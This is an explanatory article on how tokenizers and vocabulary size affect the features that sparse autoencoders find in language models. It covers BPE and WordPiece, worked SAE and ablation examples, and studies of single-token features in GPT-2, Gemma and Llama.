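# How tokenizers and vocabularies shape the features found in language models

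## What are tokens, and what is a dictionary feature?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, read and write text as a sequence of tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a single byte. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens it can handle. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before the model receives it. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of language models, often use a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal numbers into "features", which they then give labels such as "legal terms" or "Arabic script". The internal numbers come in one batch per token, so the choice of tokenizer affects both the features that the autoencoder finds and what their labels describe.

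### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use some form of byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress files. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, too few to cover all the names, compounds and inflected forms in real text. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch instead built rare words from smaller pieces, and chose which pieces to include in the vocabulary based on their frequency.

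The procedure starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever that pair occurs, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the designer chose. That size equals the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges. Merges do not cross word boundaries.

Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, a page of documentation from the company that hosts many open models, uses a corpus small enough to work through by hand. It holds five words: "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The first three merges go like this:

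| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | Words after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | h·ug, p·ug, p·u·n, b·u·n, h·ug·s |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | h·ug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, h·ug·s |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, hug·s |

Suppose the designer wanted ten entries and stops here. "Hug" is now one token and "pug" is two, only because the letters of "hug" occur together fifteen times in this corpus and those of "pug" five times. A new word such as "bug" becomes "b" and "ug". The corpus contains no "m", so a basic BPE tokenizer replaces the "m" in "mug" with a catch-all "unknown" token (UNK).

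WordPiece, the method behind Google's BERT models, differs mainly in how it picks the pair to merge. It divides the pair's count by the product of the counts of its two parts, which favours symbols that seldom occur apart. On the same corpus, it would first merge g and s, which score 5/(20 × 5) = 0.05, while u and g score 20/(36 × 20) = 0.028. Google never released its training code, and Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* gives this formula as a best guess based on the published literature. *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of tokenization, describes the aim as choosing merges that raise the likelihood a simple language model assigns to the text. WordPiece also splits new words differently, by taking the longest vocabulary entry that fits from the left.

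Byte fallback avoids the unknown token by splitting any character that isn't in the vocabulary into the bytes that encode it. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) gives the example of the Korean character 안, which becomes three byte tokens. OpenAI's GPT-2 instead runs BPE on bytes from the start. Its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens consists of 256 byte values, 50,000 tokens created by merges, and one end-of-document marker.

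GPT-style tokenizers attach a space to the front of the word that follows it, so "dog" at the start of a text and " dog" in the middle of a sentence are different strings with separate vocabulary entries. In Karpathy and Turgutlu's example, "world" is token 14957 without a space and token 1917 with one. A model has to learn from its training data that the two mean roughly the same thing. Meta's Llama 2 avoids some of this by adding a space to the start of every text. GPT-2's designers forbade merges between letters and punctuation to avoid separate entries for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". A vocabulary therefore depends on hand-written rules like these as well as on counting.

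### How large vocabularies are

For *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) built a small WordPiece vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, seeded with common English prefixes and suffixes. They used it in models of 1.25 to 35 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), trained on synthetic stories in simple language. Google's Gemma 3 has a much larger vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, according to *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026). In *Solar Open Technical Report*, which describes a model from the Korean company Upstage, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain that a larger vocabulary packs text into fewer tokens but needs more parameters to store, though this increase becomes negligible in models above 100 billion parameters.

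| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleStories models | 4,096 | Finke and colleagues |
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | Karpathy and Turgutlu |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | Karpathy and Turgutlu |
| GPT-4 | about 100,000 | Karpathy and Turgutlu |
| Llama 3 | 128,000 | *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* |
| Qwen3 | 152,000 | *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* |
| Solar Open | 196,608 | Park and colleagues |
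| gpt-oss | 200,019 | Park and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* |

Sources give different vocabulary sizes for the TinyStories models, a family of small models that interpretability researchers often use. *TinyStories* (2023) reports using GPT-Neo's tokenizer with only the 10,000 most common tokens kept. Finke and colleagues list 50,257 tokens for the TinyStories model that they compare with their own.

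Vocabularies differ in their entries as well as their size, because the entries depend on the text used to build the tokenizer. In *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, Smith, Dakhran and Cabrera (2026) continued the BPE merges of an existing tokenizer on multilingual text until it held 128,000 tokens. The expanded version encodes Hindi in about 2.4 times fewer tokens than the original, and Thai in up to 4 times fewer. Some vocabularies are also built from earlier ones. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which compares ten tokenizers, reports that Llama 3 and the open model OLMo 2 both built theirs on the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two models from different organisations can therefore split English text in much the same places, so a feature found in both may still depend on the tokenizer.

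### From tokens to activations

GPT-2's tokenizer turns the text "Hello world" into two numbers, 15496 and 995, which are positions in the vocabulary. Each number is also the index of a row in the embedding table, which has one row for every token. The row is a vector, or list of numbers, whose values the model learned during training. GPT-2 adds to it a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

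The result then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector for that position, the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes at one token position in one layer. Researchers can take it from the residual stream or from inside the MLP, where its entries are called neurons. The residual stream has 512 numbers per position in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, two small open models that appear often in this literature.

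After the last layer, an output layer turns the final vector at each position into one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The size of the vocabulary directly affects only the embedding table and the output layer, but all the computation between them starts from the embeddings and ends at the output layer. Before the first layer, the vector for " world" depends only on which token it is and its position. Only attention brings in context, and it does so layer by layer, adding to a vector that already identifies the token. A method that decomposes activations will therefore probably find some trace of the token's identity.

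### The sparse autoencoder

Studying a language model's activations one neuron at a time works badly, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of text than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons. These directions overlap, but they seldom interfere much because only a few of the properties are present at any one token.

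If that is right, one should be able to recover the directions by looking for a way to write each activation as a sum of a few items from a long list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to do this. In the notation of a recent paper by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, slightly simplified, it has two steps and a loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

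- Encoder: h = ReLU(Wx + b)
- Decoder: x̂ = Dh + c
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x is the activation and h holds one strength for each feature in the dictionary. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positively active. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up the active directions in proportion to their strengths. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the rebuilt activation x̂. The second is the sum of all the strengths, multiplied by a constant λ. The directions have a fixed length of one, because otherwise training could reduce the second term by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

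A dictionary feature, then, is one learned direction together with its strength at each token. The dictionary width is the number of such features.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the activation have three numbers, x = (2, 0.6, 0.8), and let the dictionary have four features, one more than there are dimensions. For simplicity the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and c is zero. The encoder multiplies x by each direction, entry by entry, adds up the products, and then adds the offset:

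| Feature | Direction | Product with x | Offset | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | −0.05 | 1.95 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0.56 | −0.70 | 0 |

Two features are active. The decoder returns 1.95 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.95 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.95, 0.57, 0.76), which falls short of x by (0.05, 0.03, 0.04), so the squared error is 0.005. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (1.95 + 0.95) = 0.29, and the loss is 0.295. Strengths of exactly 2 and 1 would rebuild x perfectly, but the larger penalty would raise the loss to 0.300. The penalty also pushes features 2 and 4 to stay inactive, although both directions overlap with x.

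Feature 1 might stand for the token " dog" and feature 3 for stories about animals. The loss would be the same if the two were swapped, or if both tracked spellings, because it rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, regardless of whether a person would call the result a concept. Some features respond to little besides a single token, such as "the".

Real dictionaries are much wider. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. Wang and colleagues used a width of about 16,000 for three models with two to nine billion parameters. Several of their autoencoders were newer variants that enforce sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

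### How features get their labels

Training produces directions and strengths but no names. A person can guess what a feature represents by reading the passages on which it is active, but doing this for thousands of features takes too long, so researchers usually use another language model. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, followed a procedure that Bills and colleagues had introduced earlier that year for single neurons. They collected passages on which the feature was active, typically those where it was strongest, and GPT-4 read them and wrote a short description, called the automated label. To test the label, a language model receives the description and some other text, and predicts how active the feature will be at each token. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual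 activations. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means the label doesn't help.

The first five features of one early layer in Cunningham and colleagues give an idea of the results. GPT-4 described them as follows, in shortened form:

| Label | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| the number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| the letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
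| parts of personal names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |

The two labels that name a written character score highest, and the most abstract label scores lowest. This may be because anyone can check a token for the letter W, while deciding what counts as a legal term takes judgement. Five features are far too few to establish a general rule, however. Cunningham and colleagues also note that labelling models sometimes struggle when the relevant pattern concerns the next or previous token instead of the current one.

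Later work often uses a simpler test. In the version that Wang and colleagues take from the benchmark SAEBench, the judging model reads unseen passages and predicts only whether the feature is active somewhere in each. The score is the share of correct predictions. This score is easier to compute and compare, but it doesn't measure whether the label identifies the right token within the passage.

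Both forms of the score concern when a feature is active, which is only loosely related to how the feature affects the model's output. Wang and colleagues compared explanation scores with steering success across 90 sparse autoencoders. Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activations to push the model's text towards a topic. The rank correlation was about 0.30, where 1 would mean that the autoencoders rank in the same order on both measures.

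### Ablation

To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers ablate it by setting its strength to zero. They then run the rest of the model as usual and compare the predictions with the original ones. In the toy case, ablating feature 1 means subtracting 1.95 × (1, 0, 0) from the activation, which leaves (0.05, 0.6, 0.8) for the later layers. Subtracting from the original activation rather than the rebuilt one keeps the autoencoder's errors out of the comparison.

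Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that is active mostly on apostrophes. The logit for the token "s" fell the most, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to complete words like "let's". When Bricken and colleagues ablated a feature for Arabic script, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text and better at predicting a full stop. These results are stronger evidence than a label because the autoencoder never had access to the model's predictions during training, so training did not build in a match between the contexts in which a feature is active and the predictions it supports. Ablation results still depend on the vocabulary, however, because the effects are measured in the logits of particular tokens.

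The Arabic feature shows how hard it is to separate features from tokens. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of Bricken and colleagues' training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. By that measure, the label is a good one. But the tokenizer has no entry for many Arabic characters and splits them into bytes, so the letter ث becomes two tokens. The main feature typically activates only on the last token of such a character, and a different feature activates on the first.

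A model that predicts Arabic text needs some record that the text is Arabic, whatever the tokenizer. But the split between the two features depends on the tokenizer, since a vocabulary with a single entry for ث would leave no first and second half to split. Bricken and colleagues found a nearly identical feature in a second model, with a correlation of 0.91 between the activations, so the feature is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, the second model differed from the first only in its random starting values and received its text in the same pieces, so the comparison can't show which properties of the feature come from the model's processing of meaning and which come from the units in which it received the text.

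## Why do so many dictionary features respond to one token?

In a dictionary trained on layer 2 of GPT-2 small, one feature is active on the token "c" when the tokenizer has split a word that starts with that letter. Joseph Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, calls it fairly typical of the layer. It is a single-token feature, which responds almost only to one vocabulary item and its variants. Such features are common for two main proposed reasons. Common tokens may appear so often in training that an autoencoder gains by memorizing them, and a dictionary with too few features may merge several specific features for the same token into one.

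Much of the evidence comes from Bloom's RES-JB dictionaries, one for each of the twelve layers of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Each dictionary has 24,576 features and was trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.

### The effect of common tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, argue for the explanation based on frequency. The autoencoder trains on activations from GPT-2, each of which depends only on the tokens up to its position. For the text "The cat sat", it gets one activation that reflects "The", one that reflects "The cat" and one that reflects all three words. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion pairs, but pairs like "of the" come up constantly in real text and most pairs never occur. According to a blog post on the same work, also titled *Tokenized SAEs*, about 2,000 short sequences in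 OpenWebText are over-represented by a factor of more than a million.

This imbalance would matter little if it affected only the starts of texts. Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB*, a page on a site that hosts dictionaries, lists training passages of 128 tokens, so less than 1% of the activations reflect a single token alone. The argument therefore also depends on later activations staying close to what the current token would produce by itself.

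Dooms and Wilhelm tested this on about 38,000 prompts by comparing the activation at each prompt's last token with the activations that every vocabulary item produces on its own. In more than 20% of prompts, the closest match was the prompt's own last token or a near-identical one. This held at every layer of every model they tested, including Gemma 2B, which has about 256,000 tokens, so a correct match would almost never happen by chance. In GPT-2, the last three tokens were usually enough to approximate the activation, but only in terms of squared error. A model that received just those three tokens would predict text much worse.

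The autoencoder's loss adds up the squared error over all the activations in training. Suppose that in a million tokens, "the" occurs 50,000 times and some pattern that depends on a whole paragraph occurs 50 times, and that the dictionary has room for one more feature. If a feature for "the" reduces the error by 1 each time the word occurs, it reduces the total error by 50,000. A feature for the paragraph pattern would have to reduce the error by 1,000 each time to match that. The example is invented, but it shows why training favours common tokens even when rarer patterns are more interesting to a researcher.

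If the frequency explanation is right, the autoencoder should reconstruct common tokens more accurately than rare ones. Dooms and Wilhelm found that it does in layers 5, 8 and 11 of GPT-2, and that common tokens activate fewer features. The trend is weaker for pairs of tokens, perhaps because common pairs consist of common tokens that the dictionary already covers. These results fit the explanation but don't establish it, since the model itself might represent common tokens more simply.

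### What the features in GPT-2 respond to

Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in RES-JB mainly rebuild common single tokens, and that almost 70% rebuild common pairs. The two groups overlap. They also went through the first 21 features of layer 8 by hand:

| What the feature responds to | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 9 | "Pier", "in", "told", "With" |
| A set of related tokens | 4 | numbers; "weeks", "months" and "years" |
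| Pairs of tokens | 3 | the "s" in "20s"; the token after "sorry" |
| Something that involves wider context | 4 | phrases about causes, such as "due to" |
| Unclear | 1 | |

Nine out of 21 is 43%, consistent with the overall estimate, but a sample this small could easily be off by 20 percentage points in either direction.

In a larger test covering all of layer 8, Dooms and Wilhelm gave the model each vocabulary item alone and recorded which features became active. About 76% of the features responded to at least one item. They then checked whether these responses predicted which tokens would activate each feature in longer text. For 39% of the responding features, the item that activated the feature most strongly was a correct prediction, and for 66% at least one item was. These are about 30% and 50% of all features in the layer. Dooms and Wilhelm describe the features that didn't respond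 to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens as having more interesting meanings.

The number of tokens a feature responds to also depends on the dictionary's width. In narrow dictionaries for layer 8, each feature responds to many tokens. In wider ones, each responds to a small set, and in the widest, often to just one token. Dooms and Wilhelm interpret this to mean that the most common tokens get a feature each, while less common tokens share one with others of similar meaning. A wider dictionary has room to give more tokens their own feature.

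### Merged features in a narrow dictionary

Bricken and colleagues had already found single-token features in 2023 and discussed them as apparent bugs. When they limited the dictionary to very few features, many of those features activated strongly on every occurrence of one token and on nothing else. This was strange because they were studying a one-layer model, where there seemed to be no need for the MLP to represent the token. The residual stream already carries the embedding of a token such as " P" directly to the output layer, so the model can learn which tokens usually follow it without the MLP.

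Bricken and colleagues explain this by feature splitting, the tendency of one feature in a narrow dictionary to become several more specific ones in a wider dictionary. The token " P" begins many words, such as " P" + "attern", and the likely next piece depends on the context. The model may therefore have many " P" features, each for a different context and with a different effect on the output. Their directions are similar, so a narrow dictionary represents them all with one feature that is active on every " P". In wider dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found " P" features for various contexts, though they identified these by hand and their usual measure of similarity between features hadn't picked them out.

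For example, a dictionary with 512 features has one that is most active on "the" in mathematical writing, and it makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. A dictionary with 16,384 features has separate features for "the" in different subjects. The one for machine learning makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, the one for abstract algebra does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup", and the one for the physics of gravity does so for "gauge" and "spacetime".

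These different predictions suggest that the split reflects something in the model, but the autoencoder's sparsity penalty also encourages it. Suppose the model represents "the" and "physics" as two directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1. A dictionary with one feature for each has a penalty of λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ. A single feature for "the in physics", pointing halfway between the two, can reconstruct the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. The autoencoder could therefore learn a combined feature even if the model represents the two separately.

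Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but expect the model to have some combined features of its own. A model that could only add "words that follow *the*" to "words common in physics" would make less precise predictions than one that treated the combination as a separate case.

### Where the explanations conflict

The two explanations seem to make opposite predictions about width. Bricken and colleagues describe a single-token feature in a narrow dictionary splitting into context-specific features as the dictionary grows, whereas Dooms and Wilhelm describe wider dictionaries as having more features tied to individual tokens. They disagree partly because they count features differently. A feature for "the" in physics still responds to only one token, so it can count as single-token by one standard and context-specific by the other. The two groups also studied different activations.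 Single-token features are surprising in an MLP but much less so in the residual stream, which starts out as the token's embedding.

The main disagreement is over whether frequency or merging causes single-token features. Frequency would mean that these features mostly reflect the autoencoder's training text, while merging would mean that they are blurred versions of features the model uses.

The discussion below the blog post contains a little evidence on this. In the widest ordinary dictionary that Dooms and Wilhelm trained for GPT-2, about 25% of the features resembled the vector for a single token, compared with up to 66% in narrower ones. The lower share favours merging, since the share should fall as single-token features split. But the comparison is weak, because the widest dictionary had trained on only 130 million tokens and had more features that were never active.

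Two experiments would say more:

- **Follow one token across widths.** Take a feature for a common token in a narrow dictionary, and measure how many of the token's occurrences activate its closest counterpart in wider ones. If merging is the cause, the share should fall as features for particular contexts take over. If frequency is the cause, it should stay close to 100%, and the extra features should go to rarer tokens.
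- **Balance the training data.** Train the autoencoder on activations from the same model, but with each token equally common. If frequency is the cause, common tokens should lose their advantage. If merging is the cause, " P" should keep its features, because the model hasn't changed.

Both explanations could be partly right. Frequency might determine which tokens get features, and width might determine how finely the dictionary divides each token by context.

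Chance seems to play a smaller part, at least for whole words. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares features that reappear when an autoencoder is retrained from different random starting values with features that don't. Features for single words and close synonyms are among those that reappear, while features for punctuation and word fragments are more typical of those that don't. A feature for a word fragment may therefore be a less reliable finding than a feature for a whole word.

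### A stricter definition

Dooms and Wilhelm count features that rebuild common tokens, even if the features also respond to other tokens. In July 2026, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used a much narrower definition. They studied 3.9 million features in six models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each feature, they took the 20 tokens with the strongest activations and calculated two numbers:

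- Gap ratio = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁, where v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activation values.
- Lexical purity = the share of the 20 entries that belong to the most frequent token, counting its variants.

A hypothetical feature activates most strongly on " harbour", at 8.0, and next most strongly on " Harbour", at 5.2. Its gap ratio is (8.0 − 5.2) / 8.0 = 0.35, above the minimum of 0.3 set by Cho and colleagues. Of its 20 entries, 13 are forms of "harbour" and the other seven are words like " port" and " dock", so its purity is 13/20 = 0.65, above their minimum of 0.6. It also passes their third test, which requires the top token to begin with a space and so excludes pieces from the middle or end of a word.

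If the second activation were 7.2 instead of 5.2, the gap ratio would be 0.10 and the feature would not meet the definition, even though its top two entries are forms of the same word. The definition picks out features with one sharp peak, so it can miss features that respond about equally to several forms of a word.

The features that pass do seem to be about their tokens. Their automated labels include the top token 64% of the time, compared with 8% for other features. Their directions are also closer to the embedding of the top token, with an average cosine similarity of 0.67 against 0.39. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.)

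### Which layers they appear in

In GPT-2, 364 features across the twelve dictionaries pass the test, and 331 of them (91%) are in the first layer, layer 0. Layer 1 has 17, and layer 8 has one.

This concentration is partly a result of the dictionary's position in the model. Neuronpedia lists the layer-0 dictionary as reading the vector that enters the first layer, before any attention or MLP, so a feature there can respond only to the token and its position. It is more surprising that only 331 of its 24,576 features (1.35%) pass. The dictionary has about half as many features as GPT-2 has tokens, and by Bloom's figures about 12 are active at a time. It evidently represents most tokens with combinations of shared features instead of giving each its own.

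In layer 0, about two thirds of the single-token features are for tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency. The 1,000 most common tokens account for only 5.7% of single-token features, compared with 20.4% of other features. Cho and colleagues suggest that the model handles very common words through context, but layer 0 activations don't yet contain any context. The test may miss features for common words because these words often have several vocabulary entries, such as " the", " The" and "the", and a feature that responds similarly to two of them has a small gap ratio. The low share of very common tokens is therefore at most weak evidence against the frequency explanation.

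In Google's Gemma-2-2B, no layer has more than 6% of the single-token features. But "layer 0" refers to a different place in Gemma than in GPT-2. The *Gemma Scope* dictionaries (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) take as input the residual stream after a layer's attention and MLP, so even the layer 0 input includes some context. Cho and colleagues also used a different method to find the features in Gemma, which makes the contrast with GPT-2 hard to interpret.

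Features for particular tokens also appear after GPT-2's first layer. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studies dictionaries trained on GPT-2's attention outputs. Most of the features it examines in layers 0 to 3 respond to single tokens or pairs, as do some in later layers.

### Why the counts differ so much

Cho and colleagues report that 1.48% of GPT-2 features are single-token features when the top token must be a whole word, and 17.2% when it needn't be. They calculated both percentages by dividing the number of single-token features across all twelve layers by the total number of features in just one layer. The last column below uses the total across all layers, 294,912, as the denominator instead.

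| Minimum gap ratio | Minimum purity | Whole words only | Features found | Divided by one layer's width | Share of all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | no | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

The whole-word rule removes 3,863 of the 4,227 features with a sharp peak, or 91%, so most of them respond to tokens without a space in front, such as word endings and punctuation. The rule therefore excludes some of the cases most relevant to tokenization.

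Even without that rule, the share is only 1.4%, far below Dooms and Wilhelm's 35% to 45%. The difference is largest in layer 8, where both teams examined the same dictionary. Dooms and Wilhelm's estimate would mean roughly 9,000 to 11,000 features there, and Cho and colleagues found one. The gap ratio probably explains the difference. By layer 8, attention has added a lot of context, and a feature for "told" may respond nearly as strongly to "telling" or to "told" in another passage. Such a feature still mainly tracks one token, but it has no sharp peak. The higher figure is therefore a better guide to how many features depend mostly on the current token. Very few features pick out a single whole word and respond much more weakly to everything else, which is what the lower figure measures.

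The exact counts also depend on the list of examples. Cho and colleagues found 164 features instead of 364 when they used a newer export with ten entries per feature.

### What happens when researchers remove them

A feature could exist only because it helps the autoencoder rebuild activations, even if it has little effect on the model's output. To check, Cho and colleagues ablated single-token features one at a time and measured the change in the logit of each feature's own token. They compared this with the effect of ablating random features of similar strength from the same dictionary. For this experiment, they counted a feature as single-token if its direction pointed towards one token's embedding and clearly less towards any other.

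In 178 of 208 layers, ablating single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls. The 208 layers come from seven combinations of a model and a set of autoencoders:

| Model | Autoencoders | Layers with a significant effect | Median change in logit | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
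| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

Recovery is the share of features whose token, after the ablation, ranks no worse than twice its previous position. Cho and colleagues measured it by applying the model's output layer to the activation right after the ablation, and ignored changes among the very top ranks.

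The result shows that many single-token features contribute to the model's output, so they aren't just a by-product of reconstruction. But most individual effects are tiny. A change of −0.002 lowers the odds of the token by about 0.2%, while the −0.374 change in Llama-3.1-8B lowers them by about 31%. The average drop is larger than the median, especially near the end of the model. In the last quarter of Gemma-2-2B's layers, the average drop with Gemma Scope is 0.26, compared with 0.02 in the first quarter. Ablations in early layers have more effect on the layers that follow.

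A feature for " triangle" is active when the current token is " triangle", and the experiment measures how likely the model is to predict " triangle" again as the next token, which is seldom correct. A lower logit for " triangle" without the feature shows that the feature affects the output, but not that it improves the model's predictions.

A feature might affect a token's logit simply because it points towards that token's embedding. To test this, Cho and colleagues compared single-token features with the other features closest to the same embedding. The single-token features still had significantly larger effects in eight of nine layers, although the two groups were imperfectly matched because few other features point as closely towards a token. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the comparison features lowered the logit by 1.3 on average, compared with 1.9 for the single-token features, so geometry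 probably explains part of the effect.

### Differences between families of autoencoders

The results vary with how the autoencoders were made. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless its activation exceeds a learned threshold. Llama Scope trained its autoencoders with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features at each token, and then converted them to JumpReLU. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others.

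With Gemma Scope and BatchTopK, ablations in 92% to 100% of layers change how strongly some later layer represents the token. With Llama Scope, this is true of only 31% to 34% of layers, and the token almost always recovers its rank. Cho and colleagues conclude that other features in Llama Scope make up for the missing one. However, Llama-3.1-8B also has by far the largest median drop in the token's logit. A token's logit can fall a lot without changing its rank if it started well above the others, so recovering the rank doesn't necessarily mean that the feature was redundant. Llama Scope also covers different models from the other two families, so the difference in results could come from the models.

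A similar problem affects the study's most striking number, that single-token features are 46 times as prevalent in Gemma-2-9B as in Llama-3.1-8B. The published percentages match 23 features out of 16,384 for Gemma and one out of 32,768 for Llama. Cho and colleagues explain that Llama Scope's conversion changed the activation values that the gap ratio depends on, so the test finds almost nothing in Llama. Their other method, based on directions, finds 3,759 features in Gemma-2-9B (0.55% of all features) and 2,872 in Llama-3.1-8B (0.27%), a twofold difference in prevalence. The real difference could be larger, because this method can't select more than 1% of a layer's features.

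*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a conference abstract on 3.5 million features in five models, presents the 46-fold gap as a difference between JumpReLU and TopK. Comparisons within one model don't support that explanation. Cho and colleagues matched 627 pairs of features for the same token in Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) and BatchTopK dictionaries of the same Gemma models. Ablating the BatchTopK feature typically did more damage. But when they compared TopK with JumpReLU in a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of the same width and similar training, ablating the JumpReLU features did more. The activation function can't explain both results. The remaining possible factors include the amount of training text. According to Lieberum and colleagues, the narrowest Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens and some of the others on 16 billion.

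The number of features allowed at once also matters. Cho and colleagues compared TopK dictionaries that keep 25, 50, 75 or 100 features per token, and the average drop in the logit shrank from 0.152 with 25 features to 0.036 with 100. When fewer features are available, each probably carries more of the information about the token.

Dictionary families differ most on common function words, while Gemma Scope and BatchTopK agree closely on tokens from code and mathematics. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, both have a feature for the "al" in "et al." Ablating the Gemma Scope feature lowers the token's logit by 0.38, while ablating the BatchTopK feature lowers it by 2.72. The model and tokenizer are the same in both cases, so the sevenfold difference comes from the dictionaries.

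## What does the size of the vocabulary change inside a model?

A tokenizer with a large vocabulary can give a long word like "northeastern" a single token, so the embedding table holds a vector for the whole word. If the vocabulary is small, the tokenizer splits the word into pieces that the model's early layers have to combine, a process called detokenization. Features for the whole word can appear only after the pieces are combined, so a dictionary trained on earlier activations won't contain them.

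### Bigger tables and shorter texts

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers. The vocabularies range from 259 tokens, for the byte-level tokenizer of Google's ByT5, to more than 256,000. The models have the same layers, except that the embedding table and the output layer grow with the vocabulary. That growth alone raises the total size from 1.3 billion to 2.3 billion parameters, according to *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026).

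Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens. With ByT5's tokenizer, that is about 100 gigabytes of text, and with Gemma 2's it is 471 gigabytes. A Gemma 2 token therefore covers 4.7 bytes on average, and the byte-level model processes almost five times as many positions for the same text.

A larger vocabulary also leaves fewer training examples for each token. If all tokens were equally common, each of ByT5's 259 would occur about 390 million times in 100 billion tokens, while each token in a vocabulary of 256,000 would occur about 390,000 times. Real frequencies are very uneven, so the rarest tokens in a large vocabulary occur far less often than that. A designer can leave those tokens out, but the tokenizer then has to split the affected words into smaller tokens or replace them with UNK.

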